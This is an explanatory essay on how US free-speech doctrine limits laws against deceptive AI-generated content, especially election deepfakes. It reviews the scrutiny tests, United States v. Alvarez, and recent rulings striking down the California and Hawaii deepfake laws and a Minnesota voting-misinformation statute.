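# Free speech limits on regulating deceptive AI-generated content and model outputs

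## How US free-speech law tests a rule about deception

Deceptive AI-generated content is text, sound, images or video that an artificial intelligence system has produced or altered and that leads people to believe something false. The best-known form is the deepfake, a realistic audio clip, image or video of a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Legislatures in the United States and elsewhere have responded with a growing number of laws. The US laws must satisfy the First Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech." Courts apply tests that come from older disputes over liars, pamphleteers, advertisers and church signs.

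These laws fall into three groups. Bans forbid the content. California passed one in 2024 against deceptive election deepfakes, but a federal judge struck it down in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Disclosure laws allow the content but require labels or company disclosures. Labels are visible or machine-readable notices on the content that AI made or altered it. Company disclosures are information that AI companies must publish about their systems, such as the training data summaries that California's AB 2013 requires. Honesty duties govern a model's output to its users. California's 2018 bot law, for instance, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

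### Government action and content-based rules

The First Amendment restrains governments at every level, but not private companies. A social network can delete every deepfake it finds, and an AI developer can train its model to refuse requests for them, without violating the First Amendment. Companies also have speech rights of their own, which they assert in challenges to these laws. They may object that a law silences them or that it requires compelled speech, which is speech the law forces a person or company to utter or carry. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised the compelled-speech objection when it sued over AB 2013 (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*).

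A court usually begins by deciding whether the rule is content-based, meaning it applies to speech because of its topic or message. The leading case concerns the town of Gilbert, Arizona, which required permits for outdoor signs but exempted 23 categories, each with its own limits. A sign with an ideological message could cover up to 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely. A political sign could cover up to 32 square feet, but only in election season. A sign directing people to a nonprofit group's event could cover no more than six square feet and had to come down within an hour of the event. The town twice cited Good News Community Church, which met in schools and other borrowed places and put up 15 to 20 signs each weekend to tell people where to come.

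In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the church. The town's sign code was content-based on its face, whatever the town's motives, because the limits on any given sign depended entirely on what it said. The Court added that a rule that looks neutral is still content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what the speech says, or adopted it because it disagreed with the message.

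Most deepfake bans are content-based by that definition. Whether a statute against altered videos of candidates applies depends on who appears in the video and what they seem to be doing. A rule against automated phone calls after nine at night would be content-neutral, since it would cover both a call using a cloned voice and a dentist's reminder.

Courts are even stricter about viewpoint discrimination, where a rule burdens one side of a subject and spares the other. A deepfake law that covered only content harmful to a candidate could be challenged on that ground. In the newest authority, *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with Kaley Chiles, a Colorado counselor who offered only talk therapy. State law let her help a young client accept a gay or transgender identity but forbade her to help a client try to change it. Colorado argued that it was regulating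 treatment, which is conduct. The majority answered that a state can't turn speech into conduct by calling it that, and that governments must nearly always avoid rules based on viewpoint.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, added that the case would have been harder if Colorado's rule had been content-based but viewpoint-neutral, because the Court has often relaxed its scrutiny where it saw no realistic possibility that officials were suppressing ideas. Only two justices took this position, and Kagan's example was health care. Still, a legislature that wants to rely on her argument would be wise to cover flattering deepfakes as well as damaging ones.

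### The levels of scrutiny

After a court classifies the rule, it picks a test. The tests differ in how important the government's reason must be and how closely the law must fit that reason. The U.S. Supreme Court set out three of them in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). Sokhansanj and Arnold describe two more for commercial speech, a category centered on speech that proposes a transaction.

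| Test | Where it applies | What must be true of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based rules on protected speech, including most compelled speech | It serves a compelling interest, and it is the least restrictive means of doing so |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral rules | It advances an important interest; that interest is unrelated to suppressing speech; it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary |
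| *Central Hudson* test (intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech) | Restrictions on commercial speech and, in some courts, compelled disclosures | The interest is substantial; the law directly advances it; the law is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* test | Compelled commercial disclosures | The disclosure is purely factual and uncontroversial; it reasonably relates to a substantial interest; it is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome |
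| Rational-basis review | Speech outside First Amendment protection | Some conceivable set of facts would give a rational basis for it |

The test from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 decision about an electric utility's advertising, protects commercial speech only if it concerns lawful activity and is not misleading. A state can therefore forbid a misleading advertisement, AI-generated or otherwise, without satisfying the rest of the test. *Zauderer*, a 1985 decision, concerned a lawyer's advertisements, and judges disagree about how far it extends beyond such advertising.

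The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* explains that strict scrutiny is very difficult to satisfy, while intermediate scrutiny gives the government more room. The *Paxton* litigation shows how much the choice of standard matters, because three courts each applied a different one to the same Texas law. The law required commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, reasoning that the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software. The federal appeals court applied rational-basis review and lifted the block. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

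### Speech outside First Amendment protection

The First Amendment allows governments to punish some kinds of speech for their content, as they always have. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), Justice Anthony Kennedy listed nine such categories, including incitement, obscenity and child pornography, and four of the nine matter for AI deception.

Fraud is the most obvious kind of deception that the law can punish. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates*, a 2003 case about fundraisers, the U.S. Supreme Court explained what Illinois had to prove under its own law: that the fundraisers made a false statement about something material, knew it was false, meant to mislead the listener, and succeeded. The proof had to be clear and convincing, a higher standard than civil cases usually demand. Courts also commonly require that the listener relied on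 the falsehood and was harmed as a result. A scammer who uses a cloned voice to persuade a grandparent to wire bail money meets all of these elements.

Defamation requires a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, communicated to someone else, that damages their reputation. The speaker must also be at fault. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence. A public official or public figure has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, a rule that dates to *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964).

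A true threat is a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group. Speech integral to crime is speech so closely tied to an offense that the government may punish the two together. In *Chiles* the Supreme Court gave the example of speech promoting the sale of contraband. Another example would be a blackmailer's message offering to withhold a fabricated video for a price.

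Legislatures cannot easily add to the list of unprotected categories of speech. The Court has refused to add depictions of animal cruelty or violent video games. In *Chiles* it repeated that a state must present persuasive historical evidence of a long tradition of regulation and may not combine several narrow traditions into one broad new category. A legislature therefore cannot defend a law on AI deception by arguing that any lie can be punished because fraud, defamation and perjury can. The federal government made almost the same argument in *Alvarez*.

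### *United States v. Alvarez*

At his first public meeting as a board member of a water district in Claremont, California, in 2007, Xavier Alvarez falsely claimed to be a retired marine and to have received the Congressional Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made it a federal crime to lie about having received a military decoration, and SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* notes that lies about the highest honors carried up to a year in prison. Alvarez pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal. The Supreme Court struck down the Act by six votes to three, though the six justices in the majority disagreed on the reasons.

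Kennedy wrote for a plurality of four justices. The government had cited statements in earlier opinions that falsehoods have no value and so no protection. Kennedy replied that those opinions all came from cases about defamation, fraud or some other legally cognizable harm, whereas this Act "targets falsity and nothing more." It applied to a boast whispered at home as well as one made in a public meeting, whether or not the liar gained anything. He reasoned that if Congress could punish such lies, it could compile an endless list of subjects on which lying was a crime.

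The plurality therefore applied what it called exacting scrutiny, in substance strict scrutiny, and the Act failed for two reasons. The government had no evidence that lies like Alvarez's lowered the public's regard for military awards, so it could not show a causal link between the ban and the harm. It also had less restrictive means available. Counterspeech, the answering of false speech with true speech, had already exposed Alvarez. People ridiculed him online, the press reported the lie and a fellow board member called for his resignation. An online database of real recipients would let anyone check the next such claim. In support of counterspeech, Kennedy quoted Justice Louis Brandeis, who in 1927 had preferred more speech to enforced silence "if there be time" to expose the falsehood. That condition was easy to meet in Alvarez's case but is harder to meet when a convincing fake is released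 the night before a vote.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Kagan, supplied the other two votes. He declined to use fixed categories and weighed four things instead:

- the seriousness of the harm to speech that the law will likely cause
- the nature and importance of the law's objectives
- how far the law will tend to achieve them
- whether less restrictive ways of achieving them exist

He called this intermediate scrutiny, or proportionality. On the first point, he observed that false statements can be useful when they spare embarrassment, comfort the sick or stop a panic, and that fear of prosecution can deter people from saying true things. Officials could also use a broad power to punish falsehood selectively against unpopular people. But he thought many laws against lying were sound because they were narrower, either requiring proof of specific harm to identifiable victims or covering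 only settings where a lie was likely to do damage. Trademark law, his closest comparison, typically requires proof that confusion is likely. Congress could have narrowed the Stolen Valor Act in similar ways. Because it had not, the Act failed even his milder test.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas. He saw no value in knowingly false statements about hard facts within the speaker's own knowledge, and he did not think the Act would deter any truthful speech, a point Alvarez's own lawyer had conceded at argument. He also thought the lies did real harm. In a single year, more than 600 Virginia residents had falsely claimed the Medal of Honor, and investigators could not substantiate the claims of a third of the 333 people whom the online *Who's Who* listed as holders of a top award. But Alito accepted that laws against false statements about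 history, religion, the social sciences "and other matters of public concern" would endanger truthful speech, because they would make the state the arbiter of truth. So no justice thought that a government could freely punish falsehood in public debate. The justices disagreed about lies concerning plain, checkable facts, and many deepfakes are lies of that kind told in public debate.

Congress followed the suggestion in Breyer's opinion. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Alvarez*, it passed a new Stolen Valor Act a year later, which punishes fraudulent claims about military service only if the speaker intends to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

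### Which opinion binds, and what strict scrutiny then requires

When no opinion commands a majority, lower courts follow *Marks v. United States* (1977), which defines the holding as the position of the justices who concurred in the result on the narrowest grounds. Lower courts disagree about how to apply this rule to *Alvarez*. Breyer's opinion looks narrower in one respect, since his test would strike down fewer laws. But his reasoning is not a subset of Kennedy's, because it uses a method that Kennedy's opinion rejects. A court that focuses on results may treat Breyer's balancing test as the law, while a court that looks for shared reasoning may find that neither opinion is binding.

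The second reading prevailed in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* (2026), decided by the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota and six other states. A Minnesota statute made it a crime, within 60 days of an election, to transmit information one knows to be materially false with intent to impede or prevent someone from voting. The provision does not concern AI, but drafters of election deepfake laws also rely on knowledge, intent and a short period before an election. The Alliance, a group focused on election integrity, wanted to keep saying that felons still serving their sentences outside prison cannot vote. A state statute gives them the right to vote, but the Alliance believes that the state constitution does not.

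Anoka County, one of the defendants, argued that Breyer's concurrence controlled and that intermediate scrutiny applied. The judges answered that neither *Alvarez* opinion was a "logical subset" of the other, so neither was binding on its own. They added that the dispute did not affect the outcome, because false political speech gets strict scrutiny in their circuit and would get it under Breyer's approach too.

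Minnesota also argued that the speech fell within the historic exceptions to First Amendment protection, and this part of the ruling may have the widest effect on deepfake laws. The Eighth Circuit held that the statute differed from a fraud statute because it did not require reliance. It punished the intent to keep someone from voting, whether or not any voter believed the statement and stayed home. The state's best authority was a footnote in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), in which the Supreme Court expressed no doubt that a state may prohibit messages "intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures." The Eighth Circuit read this to mean that a state may do so when the ban is otherwise consistent with the First Amendment. That reading is narrow, since the footnote's wording favors the state, and another court could well read it more broadly. The facts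 also helped the Alliance, because who could vote was a genuine legal dispute between a constitutional text and a statute. A cloned voice announcing the wrong election day would raise no such dispute, but the court's point about reliance would still apply.

Applying strict scrutiny, the judges accepted that protecting voters from confusion may be a compelling interest, but they found that the statute was not narrowly tailored because it restricted both too much speech and too little. It restricted too much because the state already had the names and contact details of every felon under supervision and could have called, texted or emailed them about their rights instead. It also let anyone "injured" by a violation sue, which invited abusive suits from political opponents. It restricted too little because an advertisement telling 16-year-olds that they can vote would have been legal, while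 one telling felons that they cannot was a crime, although both damage an election.

### Vagueness, overbreadth and prior restraint

Challengers also object to how a law is written and enforced. A law is void for vagueness if a person of ordinary intelligence cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it as they please. Courts do not demand precision. When the Alliance objected to words such as "impede" and "interfere" in the Minnesota law, the Eighth Circuit consulted a dictionary and found them clear enough, even if some cases at the margin would be hard to decide.

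Overbreadth doctrine addresses laws that restrict protected speech along with speech the government may punish. A ban on every AI-altered image of a politician would cover some fraud and defamation, but also many protected cartoons. A court can strike down the whole law if its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones, even if the state could have punished the challenger's own speech under a narrower law. The doctrine is meant to protect people who would otherwise keep quiet rather than challenge the law in court.

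A prior restraint is an order that forbids speech before it occurs. It carries a heavy presumption of unconstitutionality because it silences the speaker before anyone has proved a violation. Minnesota's statute let a judge issue such an order on a "reasonable basis to believe" that someone intended to break the law. The Eighth Circuit objected to that low standard and to the timing. With the election at most 60 days away, even a provisional order would in effect be final, because the speech would no longer matter by the time of a full hearing. States that want fast court orders against election deepfakes face a similar difficulty, because those orders must come quickly to be useful.

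How far a successful challenge reaches depends on what the challenger asked for. In an as-applied challenge, the plaintiff argues that a law is unconstitutional as applied to particular speech. Chiles, who brought this kind of challenge, accepted that Colorado could forbid physical techniques such as electric shocks. She contested the statute only as it applied to her conversations with clients, and the Court decided only that question. A facial challenge attacks the whole law and is harder to win. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state regulation of social media, the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider the full range of a law's applications and strike it down only if the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the rest. A law with one unconstitutional application can therefore remain in force against everyone except the person who sued. Accordingly, the Eighth Circuit's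 order protects the Alliance and its members.

That order is also only a preliminary injunction, which blocks enforcement while the case continues, and the state can still win at trial. To get one, a plaintiff must persuade the judge on four factors: the likelihood of success, the threat of irreparable harm, the balance between that harm and the harm to the other side, and the public interest. The judge assesses the first factor on a limited record, making what the Eighth Circuit called "an educated guess about the outcome of the case."

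## The view that AI falsehoods are protected like any others

Some lawyers and scholars think these doctrines already decide most disputes over AI deception, usually against the government. In their view, a deepfake is one more way of telling a lie. If it defames, defrauds or threatens someone, the state can punish it under laws older than AI. Otherwise it has the same protection as Xavier Alvarez's boast about his medal, and people who object to it should answer it. The political satirists who sued California and Hawaii, their lawyers and several free-speech groups take this position. Two federal trial judges have largely agreed. Other judges' rulings on this question matter because more than half the states have passed election deepfake laws, according to a count by the consumer group Public Citizen reported in The Washington Times (2026).

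### An old rule for a new medium

FIRE and TechFreedom make the general case for this view in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). FIRE is a nonprofit that litigates for free speech, and TechFreedom is a technology think tank. They wrote as amici, outsiders who offer a court their views. The appeal concerned AB 2655, a California law that requires large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, but most of the argument applies to any ban on such content.

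FIRE and TechFreedom see the fear of AI as the latest in a series of fears about new media. Authorities tried to suppress the printing press, a critic in 1858 found the telegraph "too fast for the truth," and later critics feared that radio and television would reduce politics to propaganda and soundbites. Past alarms can't show that the present one is mistaken, but legal precedent also supports the two groups. When California tried to restrict violent video games, the U.S. Supreme Court said that the basic principles of free speech "do not vary" with the medium.

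People who hold this view object mainly to officials deciding what is true in politics, and they rely on a case that did not involve AI. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit held that Minnesota had violated the First Amendment by making it a crime to knowingly spread false claims to promote or defeat a ballot question. Minnesota had argued that it was common sense that false advertising can change votes, but the judges called that conjecture and wanted evidence. They thought that citizens, rather than the government, should work out who was telling the truth, and that counterspeech is most effective in politics. They also worried that political opponents could use complaints to damage a campaign shortly before a vote, since the right to complain was not limited to officials, as the Eighth Circuit recalled in 2026.

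Massachusetts's highest court in 2015 and the federal appeals court for Ohio in 2016 also struck down laws against false campaign statements. States had therefore lost this argument over ordinary campaign material before they tried to ban false videos.

A deepfake can also quote its subject accurately. FIRE and TechFreedom point to a 2026 advertisement in which Senate Republicans used a deepfake of the politician James Talarico to present his own words. A ban based only on whether a recording is authentic would cover that advertisement, even though he said or wrote everything it attributes to him.

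Some people who hold this view would not protect every political lie. In *When Are Lies Constitutionally Protected?* (2024), law professor Eugene Volokh suggests that a narrow law against lies about election procedures might pose fewer constitutional problems, while lies about campaigns and government officials should be immune from liability. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California cited that contrast in his ruling on California's election deepfake law, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

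### *Kohls v. Bonta*

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos under the name "Mr Reagan," released a mock presidential campaign ad for Vice President Kamala Harris. An AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and said anyone who criticized her was sexist and racist. Kohls labeled the video as parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video on X and endorsed legislation against such videos. He signed AB 2839 and AB 2655 on September 17, and Kohls sued within minutes. Judge Mendez blocked AB 2839 with a preliminary injunction on October 2. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert later joined the case.

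AB 2839 prohibited the malicious distribution of "materially deceptive" election content. The ban ran for 120 days before an election and, in special cases, 60 days afterward, according to JURIST's *Federal court blocks California law regulating deepfakes ahead of election* (2024). Content was materially deceptive if someone had intentionally created or altered it digitally so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record." The definition covered sound as well as pictures and did not require that anyone be fooled.

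The content also had to be reasonably likely to cause a particular harm. For a fake of a candidate, the harm was damage to the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. For a fake of an election official, a ballot or a voting machine, it was undermining confidence in the result by false means. Satire was exempt only if it was labeled, a condition that Mendez also rejected.

On August 29, 2025, Mendez ruled for the plaintiffs. He found that AB 2839 was content-based because it singled out speech about candidates, officials and voting. He found that it also discriminated by viewpoint, because it banned fakes that made a candidate look worse but allowed those that made the same candidate look better. He also found that it favored some speakers. If they added disclaimers, candidates could post fakes of themselves and broadcasters could air fakes, and neither broadcasters nor websites had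 to pay damages. Both sides agreed that the law had to satisfy at least strict scrutiny.

California tried to avoid that result by comparing AB 2839 to laws against defamation and fraud. Mendez thought it went well beyond both:

- Unlike defamation law, AB 2839 required only that harm be reasonably likely, and it counted harm to "electoral prospects" as well as to reputation.
- Unlike fraud law, it required neither reliance nor injury.

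California replied that lies meant to manipulate voters cause a harm that the law recognizes. Mendez answered that *Alvarez* protects even knowing lies, so an intent to deceive is not enough. Breyer's opinion in that case gives California a little more support, since he accepted some laws confined to settings where lies are likely to do damage. But he also wrote that in politics accurate information will normally counteract a lie, a passage that FIRE and TechFreedom quote.

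In Mendez's view, the law differed most from older ones in the range of people who could sue. The state or anyone who had received the content could ask a court to order it taken down. Recipients could also claim damages and legal fees, even from a person who had only reposted the content. He feared that people would use malicious lawsuits to silence speech they disliked.

California did win one important point when Mendez held that protecting the integrity of elections is a compelling interest and that political deepfakes put it at risk. The legislature had cited robocalls before New Hampshire's 2024 primary that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged people not to vote. The state's expert cited research suggesting that deepfakes can confuse voters and reduce their trust in elections. FIRE and TechFreedom, by contrast, doubt that a state has any legitimate interest in protecting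 voters from false campaign speech, and they quote a Washington court that called the idea "patronizing and paternalistic."

The law failed because California had not shown that less restrictive measures would be inadequate. People injured by a deepfake can already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. The state could pay for public education about AI, set up committees to combat deceptive content, or leave the work to fact-checkers. Mendez also suggested that California could narrow the statute to punish only falsehoods that actually cause voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or only false statements about checkable facts such as the date and place of voting. It could also limit the right to sue to candidates who had suffered harm.

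Some of these alternatives are weaker than the ruling implies. A defamation judgment usually comes long after the election, and defamation law does little about a fabricated video of ballots in a dumpster that identifies nobody. But under strict scrutiny, California had to prove that the alternatives would fail, and showing that a ban would be easier was not enough. Mendez found that the state had not explored the alternatives before turning to "complete censorship."

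California argued that the law should at least survive for defamatory or fraudulent deepfakes. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which requires courts to weigh a law's valid applications against its invalid ones. Mendez replied that the law's unequal treatment of topics, viewpoints and speakers affected every application, so none was valid.

He also found the statute too vague. Whether a fake harms a candidate depends on who sees it. A satirical video of a candidate calling for open borders might please the candidate's base and drive other voters away. At the hearing, California's lawyer took no position on whether the Harris video that started the lawsuit was illegal, although the state had earlier argued that a voter could have thought it was real. If the state's own lawyer could not classify the video, Kohls could hardly have known whether posting it was lawful.

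The AB 2839 ruling is very probably final. California filed an appeal on September 19, 2025, but the questions listed in Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) and X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) all concern AB 2655. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute describes the briefs the same way. The usual 30-day deadline for appealing a federal civil judgment passed long ago.

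However, the injunction stops California's attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing AB 2839 only against the named plaintiffs. Another satirist would have to raise the First Amendment in a new case. The judge there might find Mendez's opinion persuasive but would not have to follow it, because one trial court's decision does not bind another.

### *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*

Hawaii's Act 191 avoided one of AB 2839's main defects but still failed. It prohibited recklessly distributing materially deceptive election media in disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, or of changing how people voted. It applied for about nine months of every even-numbered year, from the first working day of February until the general election. A first offense was normally a petty misdemeanor, but distributing the media with intent to cause violence was a felony.

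Under the Hawaii law discussed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), a speaker could escape liability by adding a disclaimer. On a video, the disclaimer had to stay visible throughout, in letters as large as the largest other text. If the speaker had altered existing media, it also had to direct viewers to the original.

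The Babylon Bee sued in June 2025 with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who wanted to post AI-generated images of Governor Josh Green, including one of him holding a sign reading "Free speech is cancelled." Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled for them in *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) on January 30, 2026, three days before the law was due to take effect again.

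Unlike AB 2839, Act 191 covered fakes that helped candidates as well as those that hurt them. Park agreed that the law did not discriminate by viewpoint on its face, but it still had to meet strict scrutiny because it singled out speech about candidates and ballot issues and gave broadcasters and some online services special treatment. Park also expected enforcement to be one-sided, since candidates are unlikely to sue over fakes that win them votes. Kagan's concurrence in *Chiles* gives legislatures a reason to write viewpoint-neutral laws, but Hawaii's experience suggests that courts will not uphold an election deepfake ban on the basis of neutrality alone.

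Park accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest in honest elections, although the record did not show that the legislature had considered any example of a deepfake affecting one. As in California, the state lost on the question of less restrictive alternatives. Both sides' experts agreed that better media and political literacy would help people recognize deepfakes, and the state's expert objected mainly that education would take more resources than a ban. Park replied that, under Supreme Court precedent, a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency." Hawaii had also conceded that much of the speech Act 191 restricted was already unprotected defamation, which was meant to show that the Act had many valid uses but also made it look less necessary.

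The Act's breadth made it harder to defend. Its definition included media made with "digital technology," an undefined term that could include the slightest retouching of a photograph. The state's lawyer conceded that the Act applied even to a private message that only one person saw. Clay Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, described the statute as an overly broad response to the problem. A state with a narrower law could argue that Park's decision should be read in light of the Act's breadth, though her strict-scrutiny analysis did not depend on these details.

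The order bars the state defendants from enforcing Act 191 at all, so it protects more people than the California injunction. Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Lawsuit Challenging Anti-Free Speech Law in Hawaii* reports that Hawaii did not appeal and agreed to pay more than $118,000 in legal fees. Payment depended on the legislature appropriating the money, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Joint Fourth Stipulation to Extend Time to File Bill of Costs* (2026).

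### Lies about how to vote

Both trial judges treated lies about voting procedures as a more promising target for regulation. Mendez suggested a law limited to facts such as the time and place of voting. Hawaii already had such a law, and Park faulted the state for not showing that its existing laws were insufficient. Volokh's distinction and the Supreme Court's footnote in *Mansky* gave reason to think such laws were fairly safe from constitutional challenge.

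*Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, decided in August 2026, makes that belief hard to hold in the Eighth Circuit. Minnesota's law covered only knowing lies meant to keep someone from voting, but the court still applied strict scrutiny because the law didn't require that anyone rely on the lie. The court first rejected two arguments that a state would probably make for a law against deepfakes about voting.

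Minnesota's lawyers first tried to separate opinion from fact. They accepted that people may argue about who should be able to vote, but said the law on who is eligible is settled. The judges replied that Alvarez's lie had been just as easy to check, and the Supreme Court had protected it. The line was also hard to draw here because each side could cite a legal text.

Minnesota's other argument was that losing the chance to vote, like trespass, is a legally recognized harm. In 2021 the same court had allowed a state to punish people who lied to gain access to a farm, because the lie led to trespass, a wrong that courts have recognized for centuries. The judges agreed that misleading voters can do serious damage, but said this was not enough because false statements about voting lack the long legal history of fraud, defamation and trespass. They cited a 1900 decision in which the court noted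 that the American system of elections was unknown at common law.

This is the most debatable step in the ruling, because it lets a state in the Eighth Circuit punish a lie that gets someone into a barn more easily than a lie that keeps a citizen from voting. The difference depends on how long the law has recognized each wrong, not on how much harm the lie does. Adding a reliance requirement to the statute might solve the constitutional problem, but it would create serious practical ones. Prosecutors would have to find a voter who stayed home because they believed the falsehood, and by then that person's vote would be lost.

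Two facts limit how far the decision extends. The Alliance was taking one side of a real legal dispute, and Minnesota officials knew how to contact every felon who needed correct information. A robocall that gave the wrong election day would not involve a real legal dispute, and officials would have a hard time identifying everyone who received it the night before a vote. A judge who gave weight to those differences could find a ban on such calls narrowly tailored, even under strict scrutiny.

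The decision could soon matter for AI-generated content. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Minnesota state representative, sued separately in 2024 to challenge Minnesota's election deepfake law, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Federal trial judges in the state must follow the Eighth Circuit's precedents.

### Whether corrections can keep up

The main objection to this approach is that deepfakes spread faster than corrections. A realistic recording of a candidate taking a bribe could reach millions of people before anyone proved it false, and some of them might never see the correction. California and Hawaii both offered evidence from experts, who described political deepfakes as "sticky," or hard to dislodge from people's minds, and as spreading too fast for officials to respond in time.

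FIRE and TechFreedom answer that the internet speeds up corrections as well as lies, and that public concern about deepfakes has led people to detect and refute them quickly. The first part of this answer is weak, because a correction can spread as fast as a fake and still reach people later, or reach different people. The satirists' expert in Hawaii gave a better answer, pointing out that written falsehoods are also convincing, memorable and quick to spread. If those qualities justified banning deepfakes, they would also justify banning much ordinary political speech.

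The satirists' experts also offered practical alternatives. The California expert cited Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts, and xAI's chatbot Grok as tools that can work at scale. The Hawaii expert cited studies in which crowd-sourced fact-checking reduced the spread of misinformation.

Mendez held that California had provided no substantial evidence that less restrictive methods were infeasible or ineffective. Park went slightly further and found that targeted counterspeech appeared to be a viable alternative "despite the competing evidence." That was a bold finding to make without a trial, since a judge at that stage is not supposed to weigh conflicting evidence, but both sides had told Park that no important facts were in dispute. Neither judge found that corrections reliably undo a deepfake's effects, and a state with stronger evidence that corrections fail could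 ask another court for a different result.

The states' best reply is that a fake released just before an election leaves too little time for correction, but their own statutes weakened that argument by covering much longer periods. As FIRE and TechFreedom argue, counterspeech works better the further away the election is, and it is hard to claim that nobody can correct a video in four months, let alone nine. A ban covering only the last few days before a vote would fit the states' argument much more closely, but it would leave courts almost no time to act. An order against the speaker would raise the prior-restraint problem that troubled the Eighth Circuit, and a penalty after the election would come too late to help the voters the fake had deceived.

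## The view that deepfakes can be punished as forgery, impersonation or fraud

People who defend deepfake laws reject the comparison with Xavier Alvarez's boast. If a blogger writes that a senator took a bribe, readers know they have only the blogger's word for it, but a fabricated recording of the senator taking the money seems to give them proof. On this view, a deepfake resembles a forged signature more than a false opinion, and the law has long punished forgers, impersonators and swindlers.

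### The forgery argument

In their 2019 article *Deep Fakes*, law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron made an early case for treating deepfakes as a distinct danger. They observed that people trust recordings because a recording makes the viewer something like a direct witness. They also described a harm that reaches people who never see a fake. Once the public knows that recordings can be fabricated, a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake, a benefit they called the "liar's dividend."

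California's lawyers relied on the same idea to defend AB 2839, the election deepfake law that Judge Mendez later struck down. The California Attorney General's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) stressed that the law applied only to media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. A video with Donald Trump's face on Superman's body would be legal because nobody would think it showed a real event. The lawyers argued that officials would not have to judge anyone's politics, since the depicted person "indisputably" had not done or said the thing shown.

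This view is a good answer to the fear of a government that decides what is true, because whether a recording is genuine is usually a narrower question than whether a campaign claim is fair. But AB 2839 also required someone to decide whether the fake was likely to hurt a candidate, which is a political question.

The argument from identity has more support in Supreme Court precedent. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Court explained that a made-up quotation can defame the person it is attributed to, as when a public official is falsely quoted as admitting a conviction for a serious crime. Even in *Alvarez*, Kennedy accepted laws against impersonating government officers, because they protect the integrity of government and do more than restrict false speech. Breyer, whose concurrence left room for narrow laws against lying, added that impersonation laws typically target acts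 of impersonation and may require proof that someone was deceived into acting differently.

Defenders also argue that deepfakes affect the senses in a way that print does not. Judge Laura Provinzino is hearing the challenges to Minnesota's law. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), she wrote that a claim too implausible to believe in speech or writing may become much more persuasive as a deepfake. California's expert, who called deepfakes "sticky," said that they keep influencing even viewers who know they are fake.

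None of this puts deepfakes outside the First Amendment. Common-law forgery meant making a false document of apparent legal effect in order to defraud someone, and a campaign video has no legal effect. The Supreme Court has also refused to let states merge several old exceptions to free speech protection into a new one. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Defendant Ellisons Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2023) tried to avoid the problem by relying on the speaker's intent to stop people from voting, but the Eighth Circuit rejected that argument in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*. Because California accepted strict scrutiny for AB 2839, the forgery argument served mainly to show that the law was narrow enough to survive that test.

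Most of the scholars and groups associated with this view favor narrower restrictions than California enacted. Chesney and Citron opposed a flat ban because much digital manipulation is harmless or useful. Richard Hasen, an election law scholar, proposed in *Cheap Speech* (2022) to ban only false statements about when, where and how to vote, and to require labels on altered political media. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, by contrast, supported AB 2839 in court. Its lawyers at the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2025) said the brief was also meant to preserve the possibility of future laws on false, intentional and harmful election messages. Protect Democracy (2024), a group that works on threats to democratic government, argued that many political deepfakes are unprotected speech, but its brief supported neither side.

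### Minnesota's election deepfake law

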